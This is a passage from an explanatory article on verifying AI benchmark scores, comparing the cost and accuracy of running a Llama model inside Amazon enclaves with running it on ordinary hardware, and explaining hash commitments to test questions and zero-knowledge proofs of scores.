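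Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. They ran 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks and compared the cost with that of running them on ordinary processors and on a graphics chip.

| Setup | Price per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second | Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Enclave, four processor cores | $5.80 | 1.84 | 51.4% |
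| Four cores, no enclave | $2.61 | 2.04 | 52.6% |
| Eight cores, no enclave | $3.01 | 3.54 | 48.6% |
| Graphics chip, no enclave | $0.12 | 202 | 58.9% |

The paper's summary gives cost factors of 2.2 and 21.7, which are easy to misread because they have different baselines. The enclave cost 2.2 times as much as the same number of ordinary cores, which cost 21.7 times as much as the graphics chip. The enclave therefore cost about 48 times as much as the graphics chip, and it was about 110 times slower.

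AISI allows up to 100 million tokens for one attempt at its simulated cyberattack. At the prototype's price and speed, an attempt that used them all would cost $5,800 and take about 20 months, compared with $120 and six days on the graphics chip. Most of the difference arises because Amazon's enclaves could not use a graphics chip, so the prototype ran on ordinary processors. Schnabl and colleagues estimate that a version with suitable graphics chips might cost as little as five times the normal price, which is still far more than the 5% surcharge in the Gemini paper. Neither team measured the cost of a complete evaluation on such chips.

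The enclave's limited memory also forced the researchers to compress the model by storing its weights less precisely. The compressed model scored 7.5 points lower on MMLU than the original did on the graphics chip. The 95% margin of error for this difference is about 6 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it, but compression may not be the only cause, because the setups also differed in how much text the model could take in at once. The prototype can prove that one model is a compressed copy of another, but this does not prove that the two behave alike. For a customer who uses the full model, the compressed model's score is therefore an approximation.

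The design still depends on the chip's manufacturer, which is Amazon for the prototype. Researchers have found several ways to attack enclaves, some of which infer secrets from side effects such as timing. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several manufacturers' enclaves, so that readers can choose whose signature to believe. This makes it harder to pass off a false score but increases the risk of a leak, because an attacker who breaks any one enclave gets the questions and the weights.

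### Hashing the questions in advance and releasing them later

A tester can use hashes without an enclave. Before the test, it publishes

c = H(r ‖ Q)

where H is the hash function, Q is the file with the questions and answers, r is a long random number and ‖ means that the two are joined together. The hash c reveals nothing useful about the questions. When the tester later releases Q and r, anyone can recompute c and confirm that the file has not changed. The tester therefore cannot drop the questions that embarrassed a favoured model or quietly correct the key after seeing the results.

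The random number r prevents anyone from working out the answer key by guessing. An answer key to ten questions with four options each has 4¹⁰, or about a million, possible versions. Without r, someone could hash them all on a laptop in seconds and find the one that matches the hash.

A tester can also hash each question separately, then retire some after every round and replace them with new ones. Outsiders can study the retired questions and their answers while the rest stay secret. The choice should be random, for example by using the numbers of a public lottery drawn after the test, because the tester could otherwise release only its best questions. If 20 of 200 answers were wrong and the tester released 40 questions at random, the chance that none of the faulty ones would be among them is

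C(180, 40) / C(200, 40) ≈ 0.9%

An expert who worked through the 40 would almost certainly find at least one error and could estimate how common errors were in the whole set.

Releasing questions has drawbacks. Developers can train on them and improve on similar questions that are still secret, as Singh and colleagues found with data from Chatbot Arena. New questions may be easier or harder than the ones they replace, so the tester has to run some models on both sets to keep scores comparable. The tester also needs a steady supply of new questions. MLCommons built AILuminate with reserve prompts partly so that it could rotate them.

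A hash also does not force a tester to release its questions. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) points out that private evaluations depend on the continued goodwill of their owners. A tester could make its promise to release the questions more credible by depositing them with a third party that will publish them on a fixed date. Questions about weapons may never be safe to publish, but a vetted expert could still inspect them and confirm that they match the published hash, which would at least show that the expert saw the real test.

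An advance hash also does not prove that the model answered those questions and no others. The signed record in *Attestable Audits* can, because it includes the hash of the questions the enclave used. If the tester later publishes the questions, outsiders can check that the score came from them without taking the tester's word for it.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of a score

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing why. In a standard illustration, a woman wants to prove to a colour-blind friend that two balls have different colours, without telling him which colour each one is. He hides the balls behind his back, chooses whether to swap them, and shows them again, and she tells him whether he swapped them. They repeat this 20 times. If the balls were identical she could only guess, and her chance of being right every time would be 1 in 2²⁰, or about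 one in a million, so 20 correct answers convince him that the colours differ.

A similar proof could cover a test score. The developer would publish a hash of its model, and the tester would publish a hash of the questions. The proof would show that a model with the first hash, given questions with the second, scores 61% under a published grading rule. A computer could check the proof without access to the weights or the questions. Because the guarantee is mathematical, the public would not have to trust a chip manufacturer or a cloud company.

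The proof hides the weights and the questions from the public, but in the basic version whoever produces it must have both. Either the tester must show the developer the questions or the developer must hand over the weights, which is the choice the enclave was meant to avoid. Cryptographers can split the work so that neither party sees the other's secret, but that takes even more computation.

The main obstacle is already the amount of computation required. Schnabl and colleagues report that a system that produces such proofs for AI models is orders of magnitude slower than their enclave, which produced fewer than two tokens a second. An enclave is therefore much more practical for a long test of a large model. A proof could suit a short test of a small model whose developer already has the questions and wants to convince the public that it did not invent the score.
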